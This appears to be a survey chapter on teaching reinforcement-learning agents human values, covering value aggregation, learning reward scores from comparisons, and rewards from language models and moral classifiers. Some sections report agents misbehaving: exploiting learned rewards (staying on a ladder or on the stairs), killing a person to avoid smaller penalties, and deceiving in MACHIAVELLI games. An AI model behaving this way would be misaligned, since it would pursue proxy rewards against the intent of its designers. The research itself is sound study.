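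People also disagree about what is fair, so the veil of ignorance can become one more disputed moral theory. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash. People behind the veil might choose a car that minimises harm and gives its own passengers no priority. But others can deny that rational people would choose this, or ask why an imaginary choice should count if most real people want their car to protect them.

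Voting does not avoid the problem either, since someone has to decide who votes and on what. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that adding up people's views only moves the moral choice elsewhere, often out of sight.

I̶t follows that no procedure can spare designers from making moral judgements.

Gabriel accepts that arguments about how to vote could lead to further arguments of the same kind, and does not expect a perfect procedure. These arguments are not a reason to return to searching for the true moral theory, because people also disagree about which theory is true, and those who reject the chosen one get no say.

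Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, worry instead that people may agree on bad values. They argue that some values make societies fail, so AI should always be competent, factually accurate, honest and lawful, and should accommodate different values only within those limits. Gabriel shares part of this worry, since people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal. But requiring AI to be lawful is a weak safeguard against bad shared values, because many of those injustices were legal.

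### Who writes the formula

Daniel Bashir observes that Gabriel largely leaves aside who controls the procedures. When values are scored, whoever writes the formula has much of that control. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to agree on the abstract concepts and engineers to define the properties. In the mutual-aid group, the members would then choose the word "fairness", and the engineers would choose between scores of −0.2, 0.6 and −0.64. Sometimes the people affected do not even choose the word. Osman and d'Inverno mention that a company might set an assistive robot's values in advance, while a hospital might leave the choice of values to an elected board and an app might let its users vote.

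Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, suggest that when nobody can prove a standard is correct, giving everyone it affects a say might make it legitimate to apply it to them, even if their vote does not produce better rules. They are not sure that this works, and they warn that some procedures are democratic in name only. A vote that chose "fairness" as a value but left engineers to choose the formula for scoring it would come close to that.

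They also describe ways to share the work. For example, the public could name the considerations that matter, and experts could add missing ones or veto some. The mutual-aid group could reverse these roles, with engineers proposing formulas and members holding the veto, but the members would need to understand what they were approving. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* warns that agreement on a procedure leaves other causes of misalignment in place, including unequal information. Carmen could vote for fairness without learning that the formula counts her four requests against the group. If the engineers showed her how the formula scores a month she remembers, she could object before the agent starts to learn from it.

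## Learning the scores from people's judgements

Carmen can look at two months in the mutual-aid group and tell which was fairer, even though she may not be able to write a formula for fairness. Designers can collect many such judgements and fit a score to them. This is most useful when a value depends on so many details that a handwritten formula is likely to get some of them wrong. Earlier methods also learned rewards from people, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that these rewards generally had no explicit link to particular values. Their 2026 paper on the value systems of agents proposes learning in two stages. The first learns a separate score for each value from comparisons, and the second uses a person's behaviour to infer how much weight that person gives to each value.

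### Fitting a score to comparisons

In stage one, experts compare pairs of trajectories with a single value in mind, such as two car journeys for sustainability. Each comparison gets a label y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first trajectory, τ, is than the second, τ′:

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

Here A(τ) is the trajectory's true alignment with the value, which the learning program never receives directly. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which usually gives the probability that a judge picks one option over another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use it to express the strength of a preference instead. The result depends only on the difference between the two alignments, so two equally aligned trajectories get 0.5. In their example, the motorway journey scores −1.2 for sustainability and the city journey −2.0, so y = 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69.

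A neural network then gives a reward R̂(s, a) to every state and action. Adding these rewards along each trajectory and putting the sums into the same formula gives a prediction p for the label. Training adjusts the network to minimise the loss

L = −average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss for the pair of car journeys is lowest (0.62) when the network predicts 0.69, and it rises to 0.79 when the network predicts 0.9. The network therefore has to learn how strong a preference is as well as its direction.

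The strength of a preference matters when people combine values. For example, a driver might care twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The city journey scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, for a total of 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6. The motorway journey scores −2.1 and −1.2, for a total of −5.4, so the driver prefers the motorway. If a network learned a sustainability score of −1.3 for the city, it would still rank the motorway as more sustainable, but the city's total would rise to −4.9 and the driver would appear to prefer the city.

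Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that this training can recover the sizes of the differences between trajectories' total scores. If the loss reaches its minimum and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, their learned totals differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any ranking. If the true score is a weighted sum of p known features, as few as p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover it.

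Real experts cannot report a preference of exactly 0.69. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to grade each trajectory on a scale and using the grades in place of A in the formula. A gap of two points then gives a label of 0.88, and a gap of four gives 0.98. The result therefore depends on how people use the scale. If experts use the full range for sustainability but only the middle for comfort, differences in sustainability will look larger than they are, and the same weights will lead to different choices.

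### What the method assumes about people

The method assumes that a trajectory's alignment with a value is the sum of the rewards for its steps. As the doughnut example showed, such a sum can't express equal shares unless the state includes a tally.

It also assumes that people combine values in a weighted sum with no negative weights, so a large enough gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another. This assumption fails for someone who refuses any journey above a certain level of pollution, however fast it is.

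Next, people must choose whatever is best by their own values and use other motives only to break ties. Otherwise, a driver who takes the fastest road because she is late for work will look like someone who puts efficiency first.

Finally, the method assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in parts of medicine, but they say it fails in mutual-aid groups, where fairness has two meanings. If single parents and people who help older people both compared months by how fair they were, the network would fit a compromise that might suit neither community.

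In their paper on the value systems of societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a way to check this last assumption. For each person, they calculate the share of comparisons on which the learned score disagrees with that person. They average these shares and subtract the average from 1 to get the score's *coherence*. If the score disagrees with each person on one comparison in five, its coherence is 0.8. They still assume that people nearly agree on what values mean, but they allow different groups to weight those values differently.

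### Inferring weights from behaviour

Stage two uses inverse reinforcement learning. The program starts with some set of weights, adds up the learned rewards using those weights, and calculates how an agent with that combined reward would behave. It then compares this behaviour with the real person's and changes the weight w_v of each value v by

λ × Σ (μ(s, a) − μ̂(s, a)) × R_v(s, a)

where μ counts how often the person takes action a in state s, μ̂ is the same count for the calculated behaviour, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. If the person's journeys are more comfortable than the calculated ones, the sum for comfort is positive and its weight goes up. The program repeats this until the two sets of counts match as closely as possible.

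### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated agents, whose true scores and weights they had set. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise chooses among seven actions, such as evacuating people or containing the fire. There are 1,200 possible states. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. Handwritten rules supply the true scores.

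Roadworld uses 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. It measures three values: sustainability by fuel use, comfort by a discomfort score, and efficiency by travel time.

In stage one, the networks learned each value from 10,000 pairs of trajectories in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then checked whether the learned scores ranked 1,000 random pairs correctly under various weights. Accuracy was between 98.7% and 99.5% in Firefighters and 100% in Roadworld.

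The perfect result in Roadworld came from an easy task. The network received the fuel use, discomfort and travel time of each segment as inputs, and the true score for each value was the negative of one of these numbers. To learn sustainability, the network only had to find that fuel use was the input that mattered. Firefighters was a harder test because its scores depend on context. For example, fighting the fire aggressively scores 0.6 for professionalism if the equipment is ready but 0.3 if it is not.

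Stage two recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002, and the resulting preferences were correct for over 99% of random pairs. The weights of the ten simulated drivers were harder to recover, as these four examples show. Weights are listed in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Recovered weights | Correct preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
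| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row does not care about sustainability, but the program gave sustainability a weight of 0.15. Fast roads in this network tend to save fuel too, so a driver who cares about time and one who cares partly about fuel can choose the same routes. The calculated behaviour matched the simulated drivers' behaviour exactly in every repetition, so further training on the same routes could not have corrected the weights.

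One reason to keep values separate is that people can read the weights to see what the system is optimizing for. Here the weights would mislead them, even though the routes were right. The two sets of weights could also lead to different routes if the city opened a fast road that used a lot of fuel.

Neither experiment involved real people. The labels in stage one were exact, and in stage two the program received the true frequencies of each agent's actions instead of estimating them from a sample of journeys. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is still unclear how far the results apply to real data. They had tried a similar method on a real dataset, but only for single decisions.

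### Why behaviour is weak evidence

Without people's comparisons, the scores would be hard to learn, because many different scores explain the same behaviour. Suppose a person can take action a, b or c and always takes a. Scores of 1, 0.5 and −1 would explain this, but so would 1, −1 and 0.5. The behaviour shows that a is best, but not how b compares with c. If a later becomes impossible, an agent with the wrong scores will pick the worse of the other two. Similarly, watching couriers who always slow down for pedestrians would not teach a robot whether racing past pedestrians is worse than blocking the pavement.

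Stage two largely avoids this problem because stage one has already scored every option, so the program only has to find the weights. With two values whose weights add up to 1, it has to find just one number. This probably explains why the program also ranked the firefighters' poor trajectories correctly, even though it learned the weights only from the firefighters' usual behaviour. In the society paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the weights from comparisons too.

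Behaviour also depends on what people know. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman called Alice who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building. Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A program that assumes she knows about the route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

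Rane and colleagues simulated this on small grid maps. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assigned a high probability to the wrong goal when inferring which one the person preferred. A program that also modelled what the person might have failed to notice identified the right goal. When 100 people saw the same routes, their conclusions were much closer to those of the second program. Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the return a learner can lose by ignoring such misunderstandings. The limit is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This expression equals 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99.

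### Ten values rated by people

In an earlier study, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) did use judgements from real people. They asked whether an agent learns people's values more easily if it sees the same similarities between actions as people do. For example, an agent that receives a low score for stealing sweets should be able to infer that stealing money is also wrong without trying it.

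Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". For each of ten qualities, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. The qualities were morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, enjoyability, difficulty, and the effects on popularity and social status. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were to each other.

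The learning agents were simple programs that estimated the score of an action from the scores of similar ones. Each took its similarity ratings from one of 20 language models. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose one of ten actions and received that action's average human rating, with some noise, as its reward. It could try only 25 of the 50 actions in training. Wynn and colleagues then tested it on the other 25 without further learning.

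Agents with more human-like similarity ratings generally earned more reward on the unseen actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality and 0.61 for integrity, but only 0.23 for enjoyability. For difficulty, human-like ratings did not help, perhaps because people find different things difficult. For eight of the ten qualities, the correlation was weaker while the agents were still learning; for example, it was 0.36 for morality and 0.08 for honesty.

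For four of the qualities, including morality, the more human-like agents took slightly more "bad" actions (those rated below 50) during learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents took more actions rated just under 50 but far fewer very bad ones.

A control experiment shows more clearly that the choice of similarity ratings matters. An agent learning morality took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 steps with people's own similarity ratings, and 594 with ratings that only compared the lengths of the descriptions. On the unseen actions, the figures were 18 and 438.

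These results suggest that a learner can extend human judgements to new cases if it groups cases as people do. But the learner only had to choose single actions. The raters were all English speakers in the United States, and averaging 20 ratings hides any disagreement between them. The language models are also old, and even the most human-like one had a correlation of 0.40 with people's similarity ratings.

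When Wynn and colleagues let nine chat models choose the actions directly, most took fewer than one bad action on average, so the task was too easy to distinguish the models well. Little work of this kind has followed. In their 2026 society paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still describe implementations of value learning as scarce and list Wynn's study among the exceptions.

### When a means looks like an end

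Even careful and well-informed judgements can mislead a learner. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this kind of mistake can have very bad results.

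The paper uses an example with three states, which we can picture as a robot waiting for an order, climbing the stairs with a parcel, and handing the parcel over. The reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for climbing, and a large number M for handing over the parcel. The robot can *move* or *stay*. Orders are rare, so moving while it waits takes it to the stairs with only a small probability ε at each step. Moving from the stairs always takes it to the customer, and after that it goes back to waiting. It can also stay on the stairs indefinitely, with a reward of −1 at each step.

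With ε = 0.1 and M = 20, a full round takes 12 steps on average, ten of them spent waiting, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. The robot can do no better than this average of about 1.58 per step.

We can measure how promising each state is by the reward still to come in excess of this average. If waiting scores 0, handing over the parcel scores 20 − 1.58 = 18.42. The stairs score −1 − 1.58 + 18.42 = 15.83, because they lead straight to the customer. The table shows what happens if a learner uses these scores as rewards, or a mixture of 80% true reward and 20% promise.

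| | True reward | Promise | 80/20 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the stairs | −1 | 15.83 | 2.37 |
| Handing over the parcel | 20 | 18.42 | 19.68 |
| **Average per step, full rounds** | 1.58 | 2.85 | 1.84 |
| **Average per step, staying on the stairs** | −1 | 15.83 | 2.37 |

The robot maximizes the true reward by continuing to deliver parcels. It maximizes either of the other two rewards by standing on the stairs forever, which earns an average true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

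With these numbers, the robot gets stuck once promise makes up about 17% of the mixture. If M is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, about 1.1% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove the general result for the mixture (1 − β) × reward + β × promise. For any fixed β above zero, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is optimal for the mixture earns −1 per step.

They also show how a learner can end up with such a reward. Suppose a person compares two steps from the same state, judging each by its immediate reward plus the promise of the state it leads to. Both steps have the same immediate reward because it comes from the starting state, so the strength of the preference depends only on the difference in promise. A standard learner assumes that people judge only the rewards in the steps they see, so to fit the comparisons it has to assign rewards that differ by exactly as much as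 the promise does. If there is enough data and a chain of comparisons links all the states, the learned reward equals the promise plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.1, the robot then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.12.

Stage one of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method uses the same formula for comparisons, so it can make the same mistake. Their experiments could not reveal this because the simulated experts judged each trajectory only by the steps it contained. Showing people complete journeys should help, because there is nothing left to anticipate once the driver has arrived. Longer fragments help less than complete journeys. Marklund and colleagues expect them to produce a mixture of actual and anticipated reward, which can still be enough to trap the robot.

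The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real cases. They expect similar trouble when the goal is valuable but hard to reach often, and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. In an earlier experiment they cite, an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The delivery robot that stops in the crowd to collect a reward of 0.6 per step behaves similarly. People may well give driving slowly among pedestrians a high rating because it gets the robot past them safely, not because they want it to stay there.

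One remedy is to give the learner a better account of how people choose. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy assume that people consider how promising the final state is, and show that a learner can then infer their goals whatever they believe about the future. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* likewise argues that value learning needs a way to represent why people value an outcome, as well as the fact that they do. But Marklund and colleagues warn that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a small error is enough to cause the problem. Replacing the human raters with a language model may not help either, since the experiments in *Utility Engineering* (2025) suggest that language models also value some states for what they lead to.

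## Scores produced by language models and moral classifiers

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) notes that an agent may need millions or even billions of steps to learn a complex task. Nobody can rate that many by hand, but a language model can, by reading a description of each state and returning a rating. The designers need neither a formula nor comparisons from their own domain. Some designers ask a general chat model a question about the state. Others use a *moral classifier*, a language model trained on labelled examples to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

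### From a description to a reward

The designers' program turns the state into a sentence, such as "A delivery robot is driving fast through a crowd," and sends it to the model for a rating. The program reads the number in the reply, divides it by the maximum of the scale to get an alignment score, and uses this score as the reward. Some models can rate a camera image instead of a sentence.

Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, used ratings from GPT-3.5 as rewards. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid had to find a key and reach an exit door, which earned it 100 points. Other squares held objects with fixed consequences, such as "breaking a vase". The prompt described the model as "a socially and morally aware person" and asked it to rate each consequence from −10 to 10 after giving its reasoning. It rated a broken vase −3, which the agent received as reward. When a vase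 was on the shortest route, an agent trained without the ratings ran into it in 215 of 300 test runs, and the agent trained with them never did.

Killing a person was rated −10 and breaking a vase −3. Dividing by 10 gives alignment scores of −1 and −0.3, so one death carries the same penalty as three and a third vases. Wang built a world where the agent had to go through either ten vases or one person. On the original scale, the total penalty is 30 for the vases and 10 for the person, so the agent gets a higher total reward by killing the person. This happens because a single rating can't go below −10, but the sum of several ratings can. Multiplying the ratings by a constant wouldn't help, since the penalty for ten vases would still be three times the penalty for a death.

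To fix this, Wang occasionally showed the model two whole runs and asked which was better. The model chose the run with the broken vases, and the program slightly raised the agent's estimates for the steps in that run. By the end, the agent had stopped killing anyone. It is unclear how much the comparisons helped, because Wang also reports that the agent was already breaking the vases in almost every run when the comparisons began.

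### Noise and calibration

A chat model can give different ratings to the same description. Suppose five calls about the delivery robot racing through the crowd return −8, −7, −9, −8 and −3, while driving slowly there always gets 6. Averaging the ratings and dividing by 10 gives scores of −0.7 and 0.6. Racing earns one more point for speed, so the robot slows down only if the score for driving slowly is more than 1 point higher. The averaged scores differ by 1.3, so the robot slows down. If only the call that returned −3 were used, the difference would be 0.9 and the robot would race.

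If the program calls the model again at every visit, such errors mostly cancel out over training. If it stores the first reply to save money, and that reply happens to be −3, the robot learns to race. Designers can also set the model to return its most likely answer every time, which makes the rating repeatable, but it may still be wrong.

A model's ratings can also be consistent and correctly ordered but too close to zero. With ratings of −4 for racing and 3 for driving slowly, the scores differ by only 0.7 and the robot races again. The designers can detect this by having people rate a sample of the same descriptions. If people's ratings are twice as far from zero as the model's, doubling the model's ratings brings the scores back to −0.8 and 0.6.

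### Rating whole runs, or writing the rule

A language model can also judge a whole trajectory instead of a single state. In *Democratizing Reward Design*, the model reads an encoded trajectory and what a particular user has said about the behaviour they want, then classifies whether the trajectory matches. This judgement can take history into account, so it could penalise giving all 24 doughnuts to one child even if the state contains no tally of who received them. However, the agent gets only one number for many steps and has to find out which of them mattered.

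*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes between models that supply scores themselves and models that write the scoring rule as a program. Designers can read the program, and running it takes almost no computation. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Text2Reward, in which a model revises its code until it runs, then revises it again after people watch the trained agent and comment. The same paper reports that this and two similar methods match or beat reward functions written by human experts. Another way to improve the code is to train an agent on each of several versions and keep the version whose agent performs best. This requires a known measure of success, but for fairness, that measure is what the model is supposed to write.

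### Moral classifiers in text adventures

Most early work used text games, where the player reads a description of a scene and responds with a command, so the scenes were already in words. Some researchers used the scores to change the reward, so that the agent learned to expect less from bad actions. Others left the reward alone and used the scores to change which action the agent picked, which is called *policy shaping*. An agent with policy shaping may still have learned that stealing earns reward, but the score makes it less likely to steal.

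*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) compares using a moral classifier's scores to change an agent's reward with using them to re-rank its actions. The classifier scored descriptions of actions and was trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant never does. One agent's reward was the task reward multiplied by the classifier's output for "acceptable". For a second agent, the multiplier was that output minus the output for "unacceptable". A third agent used the same difference to re-rank the available actions.

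In one world, a superhero could stop a bank robbery by persuasion or, more quickly, by violence. The two agents with changed rewards almost always chose persuasion, while the re-ranking agent did so less consistently. In another world, a post office clerk lost the reward for one form each time it helped a customer. The agents with changed rewards helped almost nobody there, while the re-ranking agent helped far more often and earned about 40% of the best task score.

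Al Nahian and colleagues think the moral reward was probably too small to make up for the lost forms. A simpler reason may be that their formula multiplies the task reward by the classifier's score. Helping a customer earns no task reward, so the product is zero however high the score is. Adding the score to the task reward instead would at least have given some reward for helping.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used 25 commercial adventure games by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. Over six months, annotators read more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelled morally relevant events by whether they were good or bad, whether they affected the player or others, and how severe they were on a scale from 1 to 3. The games' points were a poor guide to morality, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points for human experts were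 immoral.

During the agents' training, a classifier normally scored each action in place of these labels. The classifier had been trained on short everyday moral scenarios. Its only input was the word "I" followed by the command, so "I take the lamp" got the same score whoever owned the lamp. If the score f(a) passed a threshold, one method, policy shaping, subtracted 10 from Q(c, a), the agent's estimate of the expected return from action a in situation c. The other method subtracted 0.5 from the reward. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried both methods with the true labels in place of the classifier. In the table, immorality is the total severity of the harm to others in one run.

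| Source of the score | How the agent used it | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Lower reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| True labels | Lower reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| True labels | Policy shaping | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Policy shaping did better both times, but the comparison is not quite even. Subtracting 10 effectively bans an action, while subtracting 0.5 only discourages it, and the agent can still take the action if it leads to enough points. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that a reward has one basic advantage, since it arrives after the action and can reflect its consequences.

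The threshold mattered as well. When the penalty was proportional to the classifier's raw score, immorality was 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%. The classifier answered only 63.4% of a hard set of test questions correctly, and without a threshold, its small errors about harmless actions also disturbed the learning.

### Removing bad actions from the menu

The agents in these games choose from a list of commands that a small language model proposes. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang et al., 2022) uses moral judgements to shape that list. Its system, GALAD, has Delphi, a large model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, estimate the probability that an action is bad in its context. Examples with a higher probability of being bad count for less in training the small model, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets a tenth of the full weight.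 The agent then learns from the task reward alone, without running Delphi at every step.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues measured harm without the severity levels. GALAD's agent scored 1.26, against 1.48 for the policy-shaping agent of Hendrycks and colleagues, and completed 3.76% of the games instead of 3.39%. (The 25% reduction in harm that they advertise is per point of progress. Harm itself fell by 15%.)

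Adding a moral penalty to the reward as well raised harm to 1.53 and lowered completion to 2.45%. Adding policy shaping instead raised harm to 1.33 and lowered completion to 3.54%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that both methods make the task and the norms conflict during learning, and that it is easier to teach an agent beforehand what not to consider. They may be right, but both methods used a much smaller version of the moral model, which could explain some of the worse results.

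### Steering an agent after training

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is a larger collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels cover the power an agent gains, the harm it does to others' well-being, and violations such as deception and stealing. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that agents trained only for reward were the best at reaching their goals and behaved the worst. To improve such agents' behaviour, Pan and colleagues again used a classifier that lowered the estimates for bad actions during training. For language-model agents, they added an ethical instruction to the prompt. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), this improved behaviour in every category except deception, which got slightly worse.

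Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, steered agents that had already finished training. Their classifiers read a scene together with each possible action, and the final probability of an action is a mixture:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_task(a) + α × P_moral(a)

Users can change α at any time without retraining. The table shows averages over ten games, with violations scaled so that random play gives 100.

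| Agent | Points, % of maximum | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Steered during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

Mujtaba and colleagues present steering after training as better aligned than steering during training, and it is, by a few points. But it lost nearly half of the game score at α = 0.5, and at α = 1 the agent scored no higher than random play. Steering during training kept most of the game score and removed most of the excess violations. Steering after training looks better when judged on a single kind of violation, because each agent steered this way was steered away from only one kind. At α = 1, killing fell to 50, compared with 102 for the agent steered during training.

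The classifiers were right 89% of the time on average and found 90% of the violations. These rates can still produce mostly false alarms, because violations are rare. For killing, there were about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. A classifier with these average rates would catch 90 of the 100 killings and raise about 2,200 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. If the agent lost reward for each alarm, nearly all of the penalties would fall on innocent actions.

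Steering agents away from one kind of violation can also encourage another. Across these games, agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because deception was often the alternative to violence.

### Rewards from explicit moral theories

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) trains a language model to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards computed from explicit moral rules. These rules replace a scoring model such as a moral classifier, whose criteria are spread over millions of parameters. The deontological reward scores actions, penalizing the model for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. The utilitarian reward scores outcomes by adding up both players' payoffs.

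The utilitarian and deontological rewards can differ. With the payoffs from the earlier example, cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting produces a total of 9 and defecting produces a total of 6, so the utilitarian reward favours cooperation, while the deontological reward has no penalty for defecting. Anyone can work this out in advance from the two rules, which is not possible with a classifier. But the game has only two actions, and rules for a post office would be much longer.

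*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) offers a way to handle longer rules with exceptions. Its system, π-NoCCHIO, gives a learning agent a panel of advisors that acts as its conscience. The advisors represent parties such as the user, the police and the manufacturer, and contain no language model. They use the facts listed in each state to build arguments about whether a norm applies. For example, speeding is forbidden, but a medical emergency might override that norm, and a school at the roadside might override the exception.

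π-NoCCHIO therefore judges states, and a person can trace each verdict back to the arguments. In AJAR, an earlier framework that Alcaraz helped to develop, the program turned such a verdict into a number and combined it with the task reward. Writing all the arguments by hand is laborious, so the thesis adds an algorithm that extracts them from data. It also warns that agents may learn to dodge norms instead of following them.

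*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) uses Tennant and colleagues' set-up but replaces their moral reward with a score from 0 to 4 for the agent's written reasoning, given by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge assesses whether the reasoning is sound, follows duty-based ethics and supports the chosen action, and it deducts points for gaming the test. The action therefore affects the score only through how well the reasoning supports it. Nobody had checked the judge's scores against people's moral judgements, as the paper acknowledges.

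*MoralReason* (2025) rewards a language model for answering moral dilemmas in line with a chosen ethical theory. The model's score for deontological answers rose from 0.207 to 0.657 on dilemmas of a kind not used in training. Training towards utilitarianism also worked, but training towards virtue ethics did not work well, perhaps because that theory is about a person's character and often doesn't single out one answer.

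### When "human value" means importance

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Every Question Has Its Own Value*, call their method Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Human Values, or RLEV. The name is misleading here, because the "value" of a question is the number of exam points it carries. RLEV scores whole answers. A wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns

1 + min(α × v, 1)

where v is the question's share of the exam's total points and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 10, a right answer earns 1.2 if the question is worth 2% of the exam and 2 if it is worth 10%.

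For models with 32 billion parameters, RLEV raised the average share of points earned to 62.3%, from 59.5% when every right answer received the same reward. It also cut the average answer length from 247 tokens (word fragments) to 99. Shuffling the points among the questions removed the benefit, so the gain came from matching rewards to each question's points and not just from larger rewards.

These scores don't measure moral value, but the method is relevant to how accurate value labels need to be. Yu and colleagues also trained models on a set of questions with no exam points, using rough values based on school level or on another model's predictions. These models still outperformed those trained on correctness alone, though one of the gains was only 0.4 percentage points. Labels that rank importance roughly right can be useful, at least when a separate check has already established that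 the answer is correct, but moral scores usually have no such check.

### What a model's rating reflects

Designers who use a model's ratings hope the ratings reflect what people think. Wang asked 15 people to rate the five events in the experiments, and their answers agreed with GPT-3.5's except on eating in public. GPT-3.5 rated that event as if it took place in a restaurant, while some of the people had public transport in mind. The agreement is encouraging, but the test was very easy, since most people can readily judge that killing is worse than breaking a vase.

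Harder cases may have no single human judgement to match. Ammanabrolu and colleagues had crowd workers judge 210 scenes from the Jiminy Cricket games. The workers agreed with the original annotators on good or bad 67% of the time, and on the complete label, including severity, 24% of the time. Any two workers agreed on good or bad 83% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

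The choice of training data also affects the results. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced their classifier with one trained to predict how pleasant a situation is, total immorality rose from 1.90 to 2.44, but the most severe kind fell by about a quarter, from 0.054 to 0.040. A classifier can also be unreliable on material unlike its training data. Al Nahian and colleagues' model, trained on a children's comic, rated "go south" as worse than "shoot robbers". Its average scores for "go south" were 0.28 for acceptable and 0.37 for unacceptable, compared with 0.32 and 0.29 for "shoot robbers".

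The wording of action descriptions also affects how an agent behaves. Al Nahian and colleagues had crowd workers describe each action in three ways, and trained an agent on each set of descriptions. With two of the sets, the superhero agent strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier mislabelled some actions, and the agent took a mix of peaceful and violent ones.

A rating should change when the facts change. When Wang's prompt placed the agent in public, the agent avoided showering and changing clothes, and when the prompt made the setting private, it did both. The three descriptions of the superhero's actions, however, were meant to convey the same facts. Designers can test for changes caused by wording alone by having the model rate several paraphrases of each state. If the ratings for the robot racing through the crowd vary enough to reach the rating for driving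 slowly, the robot's behavior will depend on how the states are worded.

The values a model displays also depend on whether it is answering questions or acting. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng et al., 2026) gave 14 recent models 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, without telling them about the conflict. A language model then scored each whole trajectory against a checklist that psychologists had reviewed. The benchmark measures values but doesn't train models. Four of the models also answered multiple-choice versions of the same items, and their priorities differed from those they showed in the tasks. A model that favors privacy on a questionnaire therefore may not protect it when acting. In the tasks, privacy ranked last or second to last among 14 everyday values for 13 of the 14 models, and twelfth for the other.

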